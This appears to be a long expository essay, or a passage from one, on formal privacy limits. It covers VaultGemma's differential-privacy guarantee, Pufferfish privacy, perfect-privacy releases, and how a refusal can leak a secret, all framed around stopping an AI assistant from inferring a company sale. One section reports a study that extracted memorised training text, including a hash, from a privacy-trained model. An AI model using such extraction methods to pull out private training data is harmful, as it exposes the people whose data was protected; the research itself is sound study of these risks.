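An ε of 2 is a weaker guarantee than "essentially does not know" suggests. It allows a single sequence to raise the probability of an answer by a factor of up to 7.4, so if a model trained without the sequence had a 1% chance of giving the right answer, VaultGemma's chance could be as high as 7.4%. The sequence's real effect is probably much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't establish that.

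Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) explains that a document can occur up to seven times in the training data and repeated sequences count as separate records. Seven copies of a sequence have a combined ε of up to 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million.

Protecting single sequences greatly reduced the model's general knowledge. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%. The gap was much smaller on a test of social common sense, where VaultGemma scored 46% and Gemma 3 scored 49%. We would expect roughly this pattern if the noise mainly removed facts that few sequences mention, although the two models also differ in other ways.

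### The exceptions in δ

VaultGemma doesn't quite satisfy the original definition. Its training uses Gaussian noise, for which the usual guarantee is approximate differential privacy. This adds a small allowance, also called δ but unrelated to Ghosh and Kleinberg's, to the right-hand side of the inequality:

P(S | x) ≤ e^ε × P(S | x′) + δ

Here S is any set of outputs. The allowance δ again permits sources that usually reveal nothing and occasionally reveal everything. For example, a publisher who released each record in full with probability δ would satisfy this definition. VaultGemma's δ is about 1 in 9 billion, and its 13 trillion training tokens would fill about 13 billion sequences, so such a publisher would release one or two of them on average. VaultGemma's training does not work this way, but ε and δ alone don't rule out such releases. According to *On the 'Semantics' of Differential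 Privacy* (2008), the guarantee is meaningful when δ is smaller than about ε²/n, where n is the number of records. VaultGemma's δ is about a third of that rough limit.

Sørensen and colleagues worked out what approximate differential privacy implies for a reader's credence that a particular person is in a dataset. If the reader starts at p, the release can multiply that credence by at most

1 / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε)

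This is the odds limit written as a ratio of probabilities. If a reader starts at 1%, an ε of 2 allows that probability to grow by a factor of at most 6.9. With approximate differential privacy, the ε in the formula must be somewhat larger than the publisher's, and the bound can fail for some outputs.

They simulated how often the bound fails, using populations of 100 people. In one set of simulations, with datasets of 90 people, it failed about a hundredth as often as the theoretical maximum of about 1.5%. This is encouraging, but they only tested values of δ from about 8% upwards, because failures at realistic values are too rare to simulate. The bound also covers only whether someone is in the dataset. In the trade association's survey, it would limit what the assistant learns about whether the company took part, but not about whether the company is for sale, which is what the managers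 are worried about.

### Testing the model on repeated text

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation on about a million samples of its training data. They gave it 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorised text, although every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some.

Most passages in a random sample probably occur only once, so this mainly tested the case that the guarantee covers. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, 2026) instead tested text that occurs at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They kept only passages whose first 50 tokens always have the same continuation, which left 14,460. VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 7.6% of them. Llama 3.2, a model of about the same size trained without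 differential privacy, did so for 10.7%, and the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for 10.9%. With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

This doesn't break Google's guarantee, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge, because the guarantee doesn't protect repeated text. They also had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't count how often each passage occurred in it. Some of the matches may be text that a good model could complete without having seen it. That can't explain one example, in which VaultGemma received the first 20 characters of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 apparently random characters, and supplied the other 20. The chance of guessing them is about 1 in 10²⁴.

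Google could reduce this kind of memorisation by removing duplicates, but documents can repeat a fact without repeating a sentence. If a thousand documents mention a company's sale in different words, or mention only the flights and lawyers involved, the model can still learn about the sale from all of them together, even with a privacy guarantee of ε = 2 for each document.

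## Can a limit be written for one chosen fact?

Managers who want to hide a sale need a limit on how much a reader learns about the sale itself, however many documents or diary entries it affects. They can write that limit in one line, but deciding what the reader already knows is harder, and so is keeping to the limit as evidence accumulates.

### The definition

The managers first name the forbidden fact F, which is whether the company is about to be sold. They then list every observation o that the diary could give the assistant. An observation is everything the assistant sees, blank spaces included, so a diary with twenty yes-or-no entries has about a million possible observations. Finally, they write down the background knowledge θ, which supplies the probability of each observation if there is a sale and if there isn't. The diary keeps to an update limit of ε if, for every possible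 o,

e^−ε ≤ P(o | F, θ) / P(o | not F, θ) ≤ e^ε

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, so no observation can raise or lower the log odds of F by more than ε. The assistant's starting credence in F doesn't appear in the condition. The same limit therefore holds for the assistant who starts at 1% and the one who has read rumours in the newspaper, as long as they agree about how a sale affects the diary. Here is how far each limit lets a reader move:

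| ε | Largest factor for the odds | Starting at 1% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.9% to 1.1% | 28% to 32% | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 21% to 41% | 38% to 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.4% to 2.7% | 14% to 54% | 27% to 73% |
| 2.94 | 19 | 0.05% to 16% | 2% to 89% | 5% to 95% |

The last row is the limit that the managers derived from a ban on jumping from 5% to 50%.

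The condition covers everything the diary might show, even if it never does. The finance director's three trips change the log odds of a sale by 3.0, and the absence of trips changes the log odds by −0.49. The diary therefore has an ε of 3.0 even in a fortnight without trips. The managers could lower ε to 1 by adding false trips to about 17% of the diaries that have none. Trips would then appear with probability 50% if there is a sale and 18.4% if there isn't, a ratio of 2.7. But the assistant would be working from a diary that is often wrong.

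### Pufferfish

Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Pufferfish*, gave the general form of this definition. They wanted experts in medicine or business to be able to write their own privacy rules without also being experts in privacy. The expert supplies three things:

- a set of potential secrets, which are statements such as "Bob has cancer"
- pairs of secrets that can't both be true, and that a reader should not be able to tell apart
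- a set of probability distributions, each representing what one possible reader believes about how the data arose.

An output may be at most e^ε times as probable if one secret in a pair is true as it is if the other is true. This limit applies to every pair of secrets, every output and every reader who thinks both secrets are possible. The managers need only one pair, "the company is for sale" and "the company is not for sale".

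The pairs let an expert hide one fact and reveal a closely related one. If a hospital lists the pair "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS", but leaves out the pair "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy", the hospital may reveal that Bob is ill but not which disease he has. Similarly, the managers could let the assistant learn about the sale but not who the buyer is.

An employer can also choose how precisely to hide a number. Suppose it wants to publish its total payroll without letting anyone work out an employee's salary to within 1,000 dollars. Differential privacy can't be used if salaries have no upper limit, because a single salary could change the total by any amount. Kifer and Machanavajjhala show that if salaries are independent, adding Laplace noise with an average size of 4,000/ε dollars is enough, regardless of the number of employees.

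The secret doesn't have to be in anyone's record. In one of their examples, a shipping company wants to share data from its vehicles, which could be useful for studying traffic, without revealing how many vehicles it owns.

Pufferfish compares probabilities that are averaged over possible databases. The probability of an output if there is a sale, for example, is an average over all the databases that could exist if there were one. A stricter rule would compare every database in which the secret is true with every database in which it is false. Kifer and Machanavajjhala reject this rule because it would require similar outputs from a database that contains Bob and no cancer patients and one that contains 10,000 cancer patients but not Bob. The output then couldn't give a useful count of cancer patients.

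They also prove that Pufferfish becomes differential privacy if the set of readers consists of everyone who thinks that people's records are independent. If the set includes even one reader who thinks otherwise, differential privacy with the same ε no longer guarantees the odds limit. The set may instead contain a single reader whose beliefs the designer knows. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inferentially-Private Private Information*, point out that Pufferfish is then the same as inferential privacy, Ghosh and Kleinberg's limit on the posterior odds. Adding readers to the set makes Pufferfish stricter.

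### What differential privacy guarantees about any fact

The managers might hope to avoid listing readers by relying on a publisher's differential privacy alone. Bailie and Gong (2024), in *General Inferential Limits Under Differential and Pufferfish Privacy*, calculated how much protection this would give. Let d be the largest number of records in which any two databases the reader considers possible can differ. Then the reader's credence in any fact can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^(dε), whatever the reader believes about correlations.

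For the trade association's survey, with 30 companies and an ε of 0.1, the factor is e³, or about 20. The investment fund example came close to that. Bailie and Gong prove that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. With 300 companies and the same ε, the factor would be e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, which is too large to limit anything in practice.

The same bound applies to honest researchers, who learn from the same noisy data. Bailie and Gong explain that differential privacy is workable because researchers usually want to learn about whole populations, which involve many records, while snoops want to learn about one person. A sale that affects forty diary entries is more like a fact about a population than a fact about one person, so the noise is designed to leave it detectable.

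Their results also include a version of the limit that doesn't use credences. Suppose an assistant uses a rule to conclude from the diary that a company is for sale, and accepts a false alarm for 5% of the companies that aren't. The rule's detection rate is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, so if the diary meets the limit with ε = 1, the rule can detect at most 13.6% of the companies that are for sale.

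*Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) uses this kind of test to show why differential privacy can be a poor guide for data about networks. The standard test is whether a reader can distinguish two complete databases, but the network's structure may make one of them impossible. The test is then "essentially meaningless" to a reader who knows that structure. The investment fund creates the same problem. Differential privacy compares a survey with 30 "yes" answers to one with 29, but a reader who knows about the fund knows there can't be 29.

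### Whose background knowledge?

The managers still have to choose θ. They could use the assistant's beliefs, since they want to limit the assistant's credence. But they would have to know those beliefs. Also, an assistant who reasons badly, for instance by counting copies of one entry as separate clues, can exceed the limit even when the evidence is harmless.

A designer's reference prior is easier to use because the managers can check the diary against it before anyone reads it. But Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn against relying on a single prior, because the guarantee may fail for readers whose beliefs differ from it. They recommend using a set of priors that includes every reasonable one.

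The set can't include every possible prior. For any two diaries, we can imagine a reader who is sure the company would have the first if it were for sale and the second if it weren't. Hiding the sale from this reader means hiding which diary is real. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that a limit covering all readers therefore requires any two databases to produce nearly the same outputs, which they call "a total lack of utility". They also propose a variant, hedging privacy, that automatically excludes readers whose beliefs the data make implausible.

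Someone therefore has to decide which correlations are plausible, and Watson's genome shows what can happen when one is left out. Suppose its publishers had written a limit for APOE that covered only readers who thought DNA outside the gene was independent of it. Removing the gene would then have met even a limit of zero, the strictest possible. But a reader who knew about linkage disequilibrium could still have gone from 15% to 75% confident of ε4 after seeing one good marker outside the gene, a change of 2.8 in the log odds. The proof of a zero limit would have been correct for every reader it covered, but it would not have protected Watson from this one.

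Smaller mistakes weaken the limit less. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, consider a designer whose probabilities may be up to 20% too high or too low. A likelihood ratio calculated from them can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, which adds 0.41 to the log odds. A limit of 1 then becomes 1.41, which the managers might accept, but a limit of 0.1 becomes 0.51.

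This assumes that the 20% applies to the probability of everything the assistant sees, taken together. Being nearly right about each entry is not enough, because if the designer could be 20% wrong about each of twenty independent entries, the errors could multiply to a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

*Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2023) bounds the effect of a different mistake, treating correlated records as independent. If the correlations shift a published total by at most λ from what it would be with independent records, the most that a secret can change the total grows by at most 2λ. In the trade association's survey, one company's answer changes the count by 1. If λ is 2, the association may have to allow for a change of up to 5 and add five times as much noise.

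### Adding up the evidence

So far, an observation has meant everything the assistant sees. Managers would find it easier to approve diary entries one at a time and add up the changes. They can do this if the entries are conditionally independent. An entry with a ratio of 1.2 adds 0.18 to the log odds, so five add 0.91 and six add 1.09. A total limit of 1 allows five such entries, which would raise an assistant's probability for the fact from 1% to about 2.5%.

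This calculation assumes the worst about every place in the diary where such an entry could appear. But most places will be blank, and in the earlier example the blanks outweighed the entries. The managers could instead keep a running total of what the assistant has actually seen, and close the diary as soon as the next place could take the total past 1 in either direction. If they decide without looking at that place, closing the diary reveals nothing new, because the assistant could have worked out the decision from what it has already seen.

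Without conditional independence, separate limits do not limit the total. The statements about the penny and the pound each had an ε of zero, but together they proved how the penny had landed. Bai and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when a publisher repeats a release that was harmless the first time.

In their simplest example, the company has one of ten equally likely diaries if it is for sale, and one of ten others if it isn't. On Monday the managers give the assistant the real diary and a decoy, which they pick at random from the ten that go with the opposite answer. They always put the for-sale diary on the left. Any particular pair has a probability of 1 in 100 whether or not the company is for sale, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the assistant learns nothing about F.

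On Tuesday the managers repeat this with a newly chosen decoy. Nine times out of ten the new decoy differs from Monday's, and when it does, the diary that stayed the same is the real one. The assistant needs 2.1 days on average to find out whether the company is for sale.

Protecting more secrets doesn't necessarily help. In another example, Bai and colleagues make every bit in a database a secret. One release still reveals nothing about any single bit, but an attacker can reconstruct the whole database after three releases on average. Protecting against a range of similar priors doesn't help either. They construct a release that can change the odds by a factor of at most 1.5 if the probabilities it depends on lie between 40% and 60%. An attacker still learns the secret after three releases on average.

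Differential privacy avoids this collapse because it compares particular databases. Once we fix the database, the noise in one release is independent of the noise in the next, so the ratios multiply. Pufferfish compares averages over many databases, and the first release can change which of those databases the reader thinks likely. For this reader, the second release then has a different likelihood ratio from the one the publisher checked.

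### What it takes to make the limits add

Bai and colleagues worked out what a publisher must add to Pufferfish so that the limits on separate releases add up, even if someone edits or summarises the releases. They conclude that publishers need conditions like those of differential privacy. For every diary that could go with a sale, there must be a particular diary that goes with no sale and would produce each output equally often, to within a factor of e^ε. Every diary that could go with no sale must likewise have a match that goes with a sale.

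The two-diary scheme fails this test. If the real diary goes with a sale, it can appear beside any of ten decoys, but each no-sale diary can produce only one of those ten pairs.

In the proof, the releases are repeated many times. The reader sees how often each output occurs, and the databases that best fit those frequencies eventually outweigh all the others. Averaging over many databases then no longer protects the secret, and only comparisons between particular databases still matter.

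A publisher can meet the condition by adding noise to protect each entry, as in differential privacy, and then working out what this implies for the secret. Bai and colleagues divide the entries into those that the secret affects most and the rest. Let b be the number of entries in the first group, and let a be the most that the rest could change the log odds of the secret if a reader saw them without any noise. If each entry has its own differential privacy limit of ε′, the update limit for the secret is

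ε = b × ε′ + a

The publisher may choose which entries to count at their individual limits and which to bound as a group, so as to get the lowest total. When a sale affected forty diary entries and each had a limit of 0.1, the total was 4, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 55. Suppose 35 of those entries are only slightly related to the sale, and together could change the log odds by at most 0.3. The other five still count at 0.1 each, so the total is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which allows a factor of 2.2.

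They also give a formula for a when each entry depends on its neighbours. Suppose the company publishes the number of days in the year that the finance director was away, with noise that gives each day an ε′ of 0.1. The secret is whether the director was away on one particular day, and on any day there is an 80% chance that the director's whereabouts are the same as the day before. The formula gives these totals:

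| Days in the first group (b) | Contribution of those days (b × 0.1) | Most that the other days could reveal (a) | Total limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.77 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 1.6 |

The best choice is nine days (the day itself and four on either side), which gives a total of 1.2. Putting all 250 working days in one group would give 25.

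If the company publishes several noisy figures from the same diary, it needs to count the term a only once, because a is the most the rest of the diary could reveal even without noise. For ten figures, the best choice is to put only the day itself in the first group. The total is then 10 × 0.1 + 2.77, or about 3.8, while adding up ten separate limits of 1.2 would give 12.

The main drawback is lost accuracy. Randomised response, a standard method for protecting a single yes-or-no entry, gives the wrong answer with probability 1/(e^ε′ + 1), which is 47.5% for an ε′ of 0.1 and 27% for an ε′ of 1. A diary with error rates this high would be useless for keeping appointments. A total for the year can still be useful, since noise with an ε′ of 0.1 puts it off by only about ten days on average. So this approach suits publishing statistics much better than letting an assistant do the job.

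The managers also need an upper bound on a that holds for every prior in their set. If their bound is too low, the true limit is higher than the one they calculated by at most the size of the error. But if F strongly affects entries throughout the diary, there may be no choice of b that gives a useful total.

These results cover repeated releases from one database, but the managers' visitors' book is a separate database that a sale also affects. Kifer and Machanavajjhala say that two people with correlated data must coordinate before publishing, and that each must specify how the other's data might depend on their own. In practice, the managers would have to treat the diary and the visitors' book as one large table.

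### Counting from the start

The managers can't reset the count every Monday, as the example of doubling the odds each week showed. A stricter weekly limit only delays the problem. With an ε of 0.1 a week, an assistant can still raise the probability it gives the fact from 1% to 65% in a year.

The managers therefore have to count from the credence the assistant had before reading the first entry. With a total limit of 1, the diary may never raise the assistant's credence from 1% to above 2.7%, however long the job lasts.

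The assistant may also learn about the sale from a newspaper, and that change in belief isn't due to the diary. The baseline is therefore what the assistant would believe now, from its starting credence and the newspaper, if it had never opened the diary. If newspaper reports alone would have taken the assistant from 1% to 30%, the diary may move it as high as 54% or as low as 14%. Kifer and colleagues prefer a similar comparison for the census, but they imagine replacing one person's record, while the managers have to imagine removing the whole diary.

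A newspaper can also make old diary entries more revealing, as the 1000 Genomes catalogue did with Watson's genome. The managers could therefore break their limit without showing the assistant anything new. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover readers who already know what the newspapers may print later, and nobody can list all of that in advance.

Once the total reaches its limit, the managers can't switch to showing only entries that point the other way, because the choice of entries would itself be a clue. They can either take the diary away or restrict it to entries that are equally probable with and without a sale, given everything the assistant has already seen.

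## What can still be learned if credence in the forbidden fact must not move?

A diary entry that is equally probable with and without a sale has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the managers could show it to the assistant even under an update limit of zero. If they set the limit to zero from the first day, the assistant would see only entries of this kind. The diary's usefulness would then depend mainly on what the managers can assume about the assistant's background knowledge.

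### The hint that defeats every useful release

Dwork credited Dalenius with the goal of a zero limit for everybody, and her example of Turing's height shows how a hint can defeat it. Dwork and Naor (2010) prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that such a hint exists for any useful database.

The proof uses bits rather than heights. Suppose the diary shows whether the chair's dentist appointment is in the morning or the afternoon, and the assistant thinks these equally likely whether or not the company is for sale. A friend who knows both answers truthfully tells the assistant either "it's in the morning if there's a sale and in the afternoon if there isn't" or the reverse. The hint and the appointment time each have a likelihood ratio of 1 on their own, but together they prove whether the company is for sale, just as "the pound landed heads" and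 "the coins match" together proved how the penny had landed.

The friend has to choose the entry carefully. If the assistant already thought a morning appointment 70% likely, the hint alone would have a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. The friend can lower this ratio by combining several entries. If five independent appointments each have a 70% chance of being in the morning, the number of morning appointments is odd with probability 50.5%, and a hint tied to whether that number is odd or even has a ratio of only 1.02. Dwork and Naor use a more efficient tool, a randomness extractor, which turns answers that are merely hard to guess into bits that are almost evenly balanced. Their method requires about three bits of unpredictability in the release for each bit of the secret, plus a margin. Most published tables probably have far more than that.

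Adding noise to the release doesn't help if the reader still gets most of the answers right. The friend can include error-correcting information in the hint, which lets the reader recover the same bits from slightly wrong answers.

Dwork and Naor's conclusion that "the obstacle is usefulness itself" depends on allowing the reader any background knowledge whatever. In this example, the useful release does no harm until the hint arrives, and the proof assumes that the release is nearly harmless to a reader without a hint. Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", and a friend who knows the secret could simply reveal it.

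Encryption lets a recipient read a message that an eavesdropper can't, because only the recipient has the key. A key can't protect a secret in a database this way, because the person who is supposed to learn from the database is also the one who is not supposed to learn the secret.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved a related result in 2011, which they called the "no free lunch" theorem. According to lecture slides from Duke University (2012), it shows that nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assuming something about how the data arose and what the adversary knows. The theorem relies on readers with extreme beliefs, like those that prevent a Pufferfish limit from covering every prior, rather than on a friend with a hint.

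### Zero leakage when the correlations are known

The managers can do much better if they know how a sale affects the diary. Suppose the finance director is equally likely to spend each week at head office, abroad or in the competitor's city. The probability that a sale is under way is 20% if the director is at head office, 50% if abroad and 80% if in the competitor's city. Before learning anything, a reader gives a sale a probability of 50%.

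Now suppose the reader is told only whether the director is abroad. If the answer is yes, the probability of a sale is 50%. If the answer is no, the director is equally likely to be in either of the other two places, and the average of 20% and 80% is also 50%. The reader's credence in a sale therefore stays at 50% either way, but the answer provides, on average, 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of entropy in the director's location.

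This also works for the assistant who starts at 1%. By Bayes' rule, the figures above imply that the director is abroad in a third of weeks with a sale and a third of weeks without one. The answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who agrees about how a sale affects the director's travel.

Researchers call this "perfect privacy", and they know exactly when it is possible. Let X be the data, here the director's location. Give each value of X a number, not all of them zero. Multiply each number by the probability of F at that value and add up the results, then do the same with the probability of not-F. If some choice of numbers makes both totals zero, the conditional distributions of F given X are linearly dependent. In the example, the numbers 1, −2 and 1 work:

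0.2 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0

0.8 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0

These numbers represent a change in the reader's beliefs about X that keeps their credence in F the same. If a signal makes "abroad" less likely and the other two locations more likely by equal amounts, the effects on their credence in F cancel.

Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, credit earlier researchers with proving that a release can reveal something about X and nothing about F if and only if such numbers exist. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, derive the same condition differently and give a method for constructing the release. The publisher sends one of two signals. Each starts with probability one half, and the publisher shifts these probabilities for each value of X in proportion to that value's number divided by that value's probability.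 For the director's location, one signal never appears when the director is abroad and appears 75% of the time otherwise. This release carries 0.46 bits of information, half as much as answering the question, and Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fall well short of the best release.

If F is a yes-or-no fact and X has at least three possible values, suitable numbers always exist, because two equations cannot determine three unknowns. If X has only two values, they exist only when X and F are independent. The managers therefore can't release even part of the entry that shows whether the director made the three trips, because any informative signal about the trips, however noisy, would also change the assistant's credence in a sale.

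### Finding the best release

Rassouli and Gündüz show how to find the most informative release by linear programming, a standard method for getting the most out of a quantity subject to fixed constraints. In their example, X has four values:

| Value of X | Probability | Probability of F at that value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 30% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 80% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 50% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 40% |

The overall probability of F is 46.25%, and no way of dividing the four values into groups keeps it there, so the publisher has to randomise. The best release has three signals, each of which narrows X to two possible values, with probabilities that keep F at 46.25%. After the first signal, for instance, X has value 1 with probability 67.5% and value 2 with probability 32.5%. The release conveys 0.906 of X's 1.75 bits, and someone who uses it to guess X is wrong 28% of the time, compared with 50% without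 it.

The publisher can safely do this only once. If it draws a second signal for the same X with fresh randomness, the two signals differ about one time in ten, and then only one value of X is compatible with both. The reader then knows X, and the probability of F falls to 30% or rises to 80%. Calmon and colleagues explicitly assume a single release and a reader with no other information about the secret.

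Some correlations make it impossible to learn anything from the data without also learning something about the secret. Rassouli and Gündüz prove this for any signal made from the data alone when the secret and the data are numbers that together follow a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution and are correlated even slightly. A publisher who can also see the secret can avoid the problem by subtracting the part of the data that can be predicted from the secret.

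The number of bits a release conveys is also a poor guide to whether it is useful. Calmon and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable ratio of leaked to useful information falls exponentially as independent cases are pooled. Suppose ten unrelated companies each have a secret, whether the company is for sale, and a yes-or-no diary entry that matches it 75% of the time, with both answers equally common. The theorem then implies that some release leaks at most about a millionth of a bit about the secrets for each bit it conveys about the entries. One such release is whether the number of "yes" entries is odd or even, which probably nobody would want to know. It reveals nothing about any one company's secret, and it multiplies the odds that an odd number of the companies are for sale by at most 1.002.

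An assistant who has to book the director's hotel would have a similar complaint about being told "not abroad". Rassouli and Gündüz can optimise for other goals, such as the chance of guessing X or the average squared error, but managers would have to choose a goal that fits the job.

### When the sender knows the secret

The managers know whether the company is for sale, so they can use that knowledge when they decide what to tell the assistant. *Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) studies this kind of sender. In its main example, a recommender knows a job applicant's age and whether the applicant is qualified. The recommender wants to tell an employer as much as possible about the qualification and nothing about the age, although the two are correlated.

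For the diary, suppose the assistant needs to know whether the director will be away next week. The director is away in 80% of weeks with a sale and 30% of weeks without one, so a plain answer of "away" has a likelihood ratio of 2.7. The best zero-leakage release for such a case uses three messages:

| Message | Probability if there is a sale | Probability if there is no sale | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
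| "Away" | 30% | 30% | The director is away |
| "In the office" | 20% | 20% | The director is in the office |
| "Can't say" | 50% | 50% | Away if there is a sale, in the office if not |

To produce these probabilities, the managers say "away" three times in eight when there is a sale and the director is away, and "in the office" two times in seven when there is no sale and the director is in. The rest of the time in these two cases, they say "can't say". In the other two cases, they always say truthfully where the director is.

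This restriction barely reduces what the ordinary assistant can learn. An assistant who thinks a sale is 1% likely takes "can't say" to mean that the director is almost certainly in, and is right about where the director is 99.5% of the time overall. The newspaper reader, who starts out thinking a sale is 30% likely, is right 85% of the time, compared with 55% without any message.

However, the messages can reveal the forbidden fact if the assistant can check them later. An assistant who hears "can't say" and then finds the director's office empty knows that there is a sale, because that combination never occurs without one. The empty office alone would have had a ratio of only 2.7. Similarly, an employer who hires an applicant and watches them work could combine what they see with a recommendation of this kind to determine the applicant's age group.

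When the question has only two answers, such as "qualified" or "not qualified", He and colleagues prove that one zero-leakage recommendation is best for every employer, whatever the employer uses it for. A single agency could therefore assess applicants for all employers. With three or more answers, different employers may need different recommendations. Similarly, McIver, Nunes and colleagues find in *On Privacy and Accuracy in Data Releases* that when data are correlated, no method of adding noise gives the best accuracy, or the best privacy, in every situation.

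The title *Private Private Information* refers to a more general problem, in which several people each receive a signal about the same question but learn nothing about one another's signals. Suppose three people each see their own coin toss, and the question is which side came up more often. Each person can answer correctly 75% of the time but learns nothing about the other tosses. Each coin carries 0.19 bits about the answer, which adds up to 0.57 bits, although the three coins together determine the answer and so carry one full bit. *Private Private Information* describes this as dividing an information pie whose pieces always add up to less than the whole.

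For two people and a yes-or-no question, they found an exact test of whether either person could be told more without making the other worse informed or the signals dependent. Let F₁(x) be the probability that the first person's credence in "yes" ends up at or below x, and F₂ the same for the second person. Nobody can be told more if and only if

F₁(x) = 1 − F₂⁻¹(1 − x)

For example, each person could get a random number between 0 and 1, and the answer could be "yes" if the numbers add up to more than 1. Someone who sees 0.7 then has a credence of 70% in "yes". Both F₁(x) and F₂(x) equal x, so this example satisfies the test.

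### What a small ε buys back

Wang and colleagues extended the recommender's problem to allow an update limit of ε instead of zero. When the secret is a yes-or-no fact, they show that the best release needs at most four signals. Two of them settle the reader's question. The other two leave it open, and one raises the odds of the secret to the limit while the other lowers them to the limit.

Here is what such a release would do for the newspaper reader in the example of the director's absence:

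| ε | Credence in a sale after starting at 30% | Chance of being right about the director |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 28% to 32% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 21% to 41% | 91% |
| 1.25 (a plain answer) | 11% to 53% | 100% |

An ε of 0.1 recovers about 1 of the 15 percentage points lost under the zero limit, and an ε of 0.5 recovers about 6. The assistant who starts at 1% had only half a point to recover.

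Other decisions gain more. For some common ways of scoring a decision, Wang and colleagues found that raising ε from zero to about 1 can as much as double the value of the release. They also prove that for any ε above zero, there is a decision for which the gain is as large as we like. That can happen if zero leakage leaves the reader just short of the confidence at which acting is worthwhile, so a small extra movement changes what the reader does. The managers can't infer much about ordinary decisions from this result, because the decision is chosen to fit the theorem. An ε of 1 is also not very small, since it allows the newspaper reader's credence to rise from 30% to 54%.

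### If the assumed correlations are wrong

All of these constructions depend on someone supplying a table of probabilities. The question "is the director abroad?" was harmless because the table had the director abroad equally often with and without a sale. If the true figures are 40% with a sale and 30% without, the answer "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 and raises the newspaper reader's credence in a sale from 30% to 36%, which is a small leak, although the managers had promised there would be none.

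The three messages are more sensitive. Suppose the director is really away in 90% of weeks with a sale, but the managers designed the messages assuming 80%. The message would then be "in the office" in 10% of weeks with a sale and still in 20% of weeks without one. Receiving that message would halve the odds of a sale, which takes the newspaper reader from 30% to 18%.

A designer who misses a correlation completely, as in the example of a zero limit for APOE, does much worse. If X and F are independent in the designer's table, Rassouli and Gündüz's method is to publish all of X.

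The table can also be right while the reader knows something that the designer left out. The reader in the earlier example thinks the director is equally likely to be at head office, abroad or in the competitor's city. If this reader finds the director's office at head office empty, the probability of a sale rises from 50% to 65%. If the reader has already been told "not abroad", the empty office means that the director is in the competitor's city, and the probability rises to 80%. The supposedly harmless answer raises the likelihood ratio of the empty office from 1.9 to 4. It plays the same role as the friend's hint in Dwork and Naor's proof, although it came from the managers.

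The managers could try to design a release that leaks nothing under any of several tables. Each table adds an equation that the release must satisfy. For a yes-or-no fact, some informative release is certain to exist if X has at least two more values than there are tables. With only three locations, a second table that disagrees with the first will usually rule out every informative release. A diary with twenty yes-or-no entries has about a million possible values, so it allows an informative release under many more tables, though that release may be no more useful than knowing whether the number of appointments is odd. If the managers insist on covering every possible table, no informative release satisfies all the equations, which is the situation the no-free-lunch theorem describes.

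## How could a reasoner be made to keep the limit?

After choosing a limit, the managers still have to make the assistant keep it. They could withhold some diary entries from the assistant, show it inaccurate versions, or hand over the whole diary and ask it not to change its mind about a sale. In each case, somebody has to work out what the diary reveals about a sale, and may then learn what the limit was meant to hide.

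### When a refusal gives the answer

Suppose a gatekeeper reads the diary first and enforces the odds limit of 19. The assistant asks whether the finance director made three trips to the competitor's city. The gatekeeper answers if the truth is "no", which has a likelihood ratio of 0.61, but refuses to answer if it is "yes", which has a ratio of 20.

This gatekeeper refuses only when the trips took place, so a refusal has a probability of 40% if there is a sale and 2% if there isn't. Its likelihood ratio is 20, the same as for the trips themselves. An assistant that knows how the gatekeeper decides will raise its probability of a sale from 1% to 17% when it hears the refusal, as it would if it had seen the trips.

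*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) identified this problem in systems that decide which database questions to answer. Researchers could already check whether a finished list of true answers gives away a secret. The paper pointed out that an auditor can't simply run such a check before each new answer, because the check ignores what the refusals reveal. Its remedy is to let the auditor use only information that the questioner already has. The questioner could then predict, or simulate, every refusal, and so learns nothing from it.

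Under this rule, the gatekeeper has to refuse the question about the trips whether or not they took place, because one of the two possible answers would break the limit. A refusal is then certain with or without a sale, so its ratio is 1. But the assistant also misses the harmless answer "no", which is the true answer about 98% of the time.

*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) gives an even more extreme example. A cake shop wants to send a customer a coupon, so it asks whether her birthday falls in the seven days starting on day 260 of the year. The answer is "no". The next day the shop asks about the seven days starting on day 261. The first answer has ruled out all of these except day 267, so a "yes" would reveal her exact birthday. If she has set a limit that forbids this, her software must refuse to answer, although the answer would be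 "no" for 357 of the 358 birthdays that are still possible. If the software looked at her real birthday first, it would refuse only if she was born on day 267, so the refusal would reveal the date.

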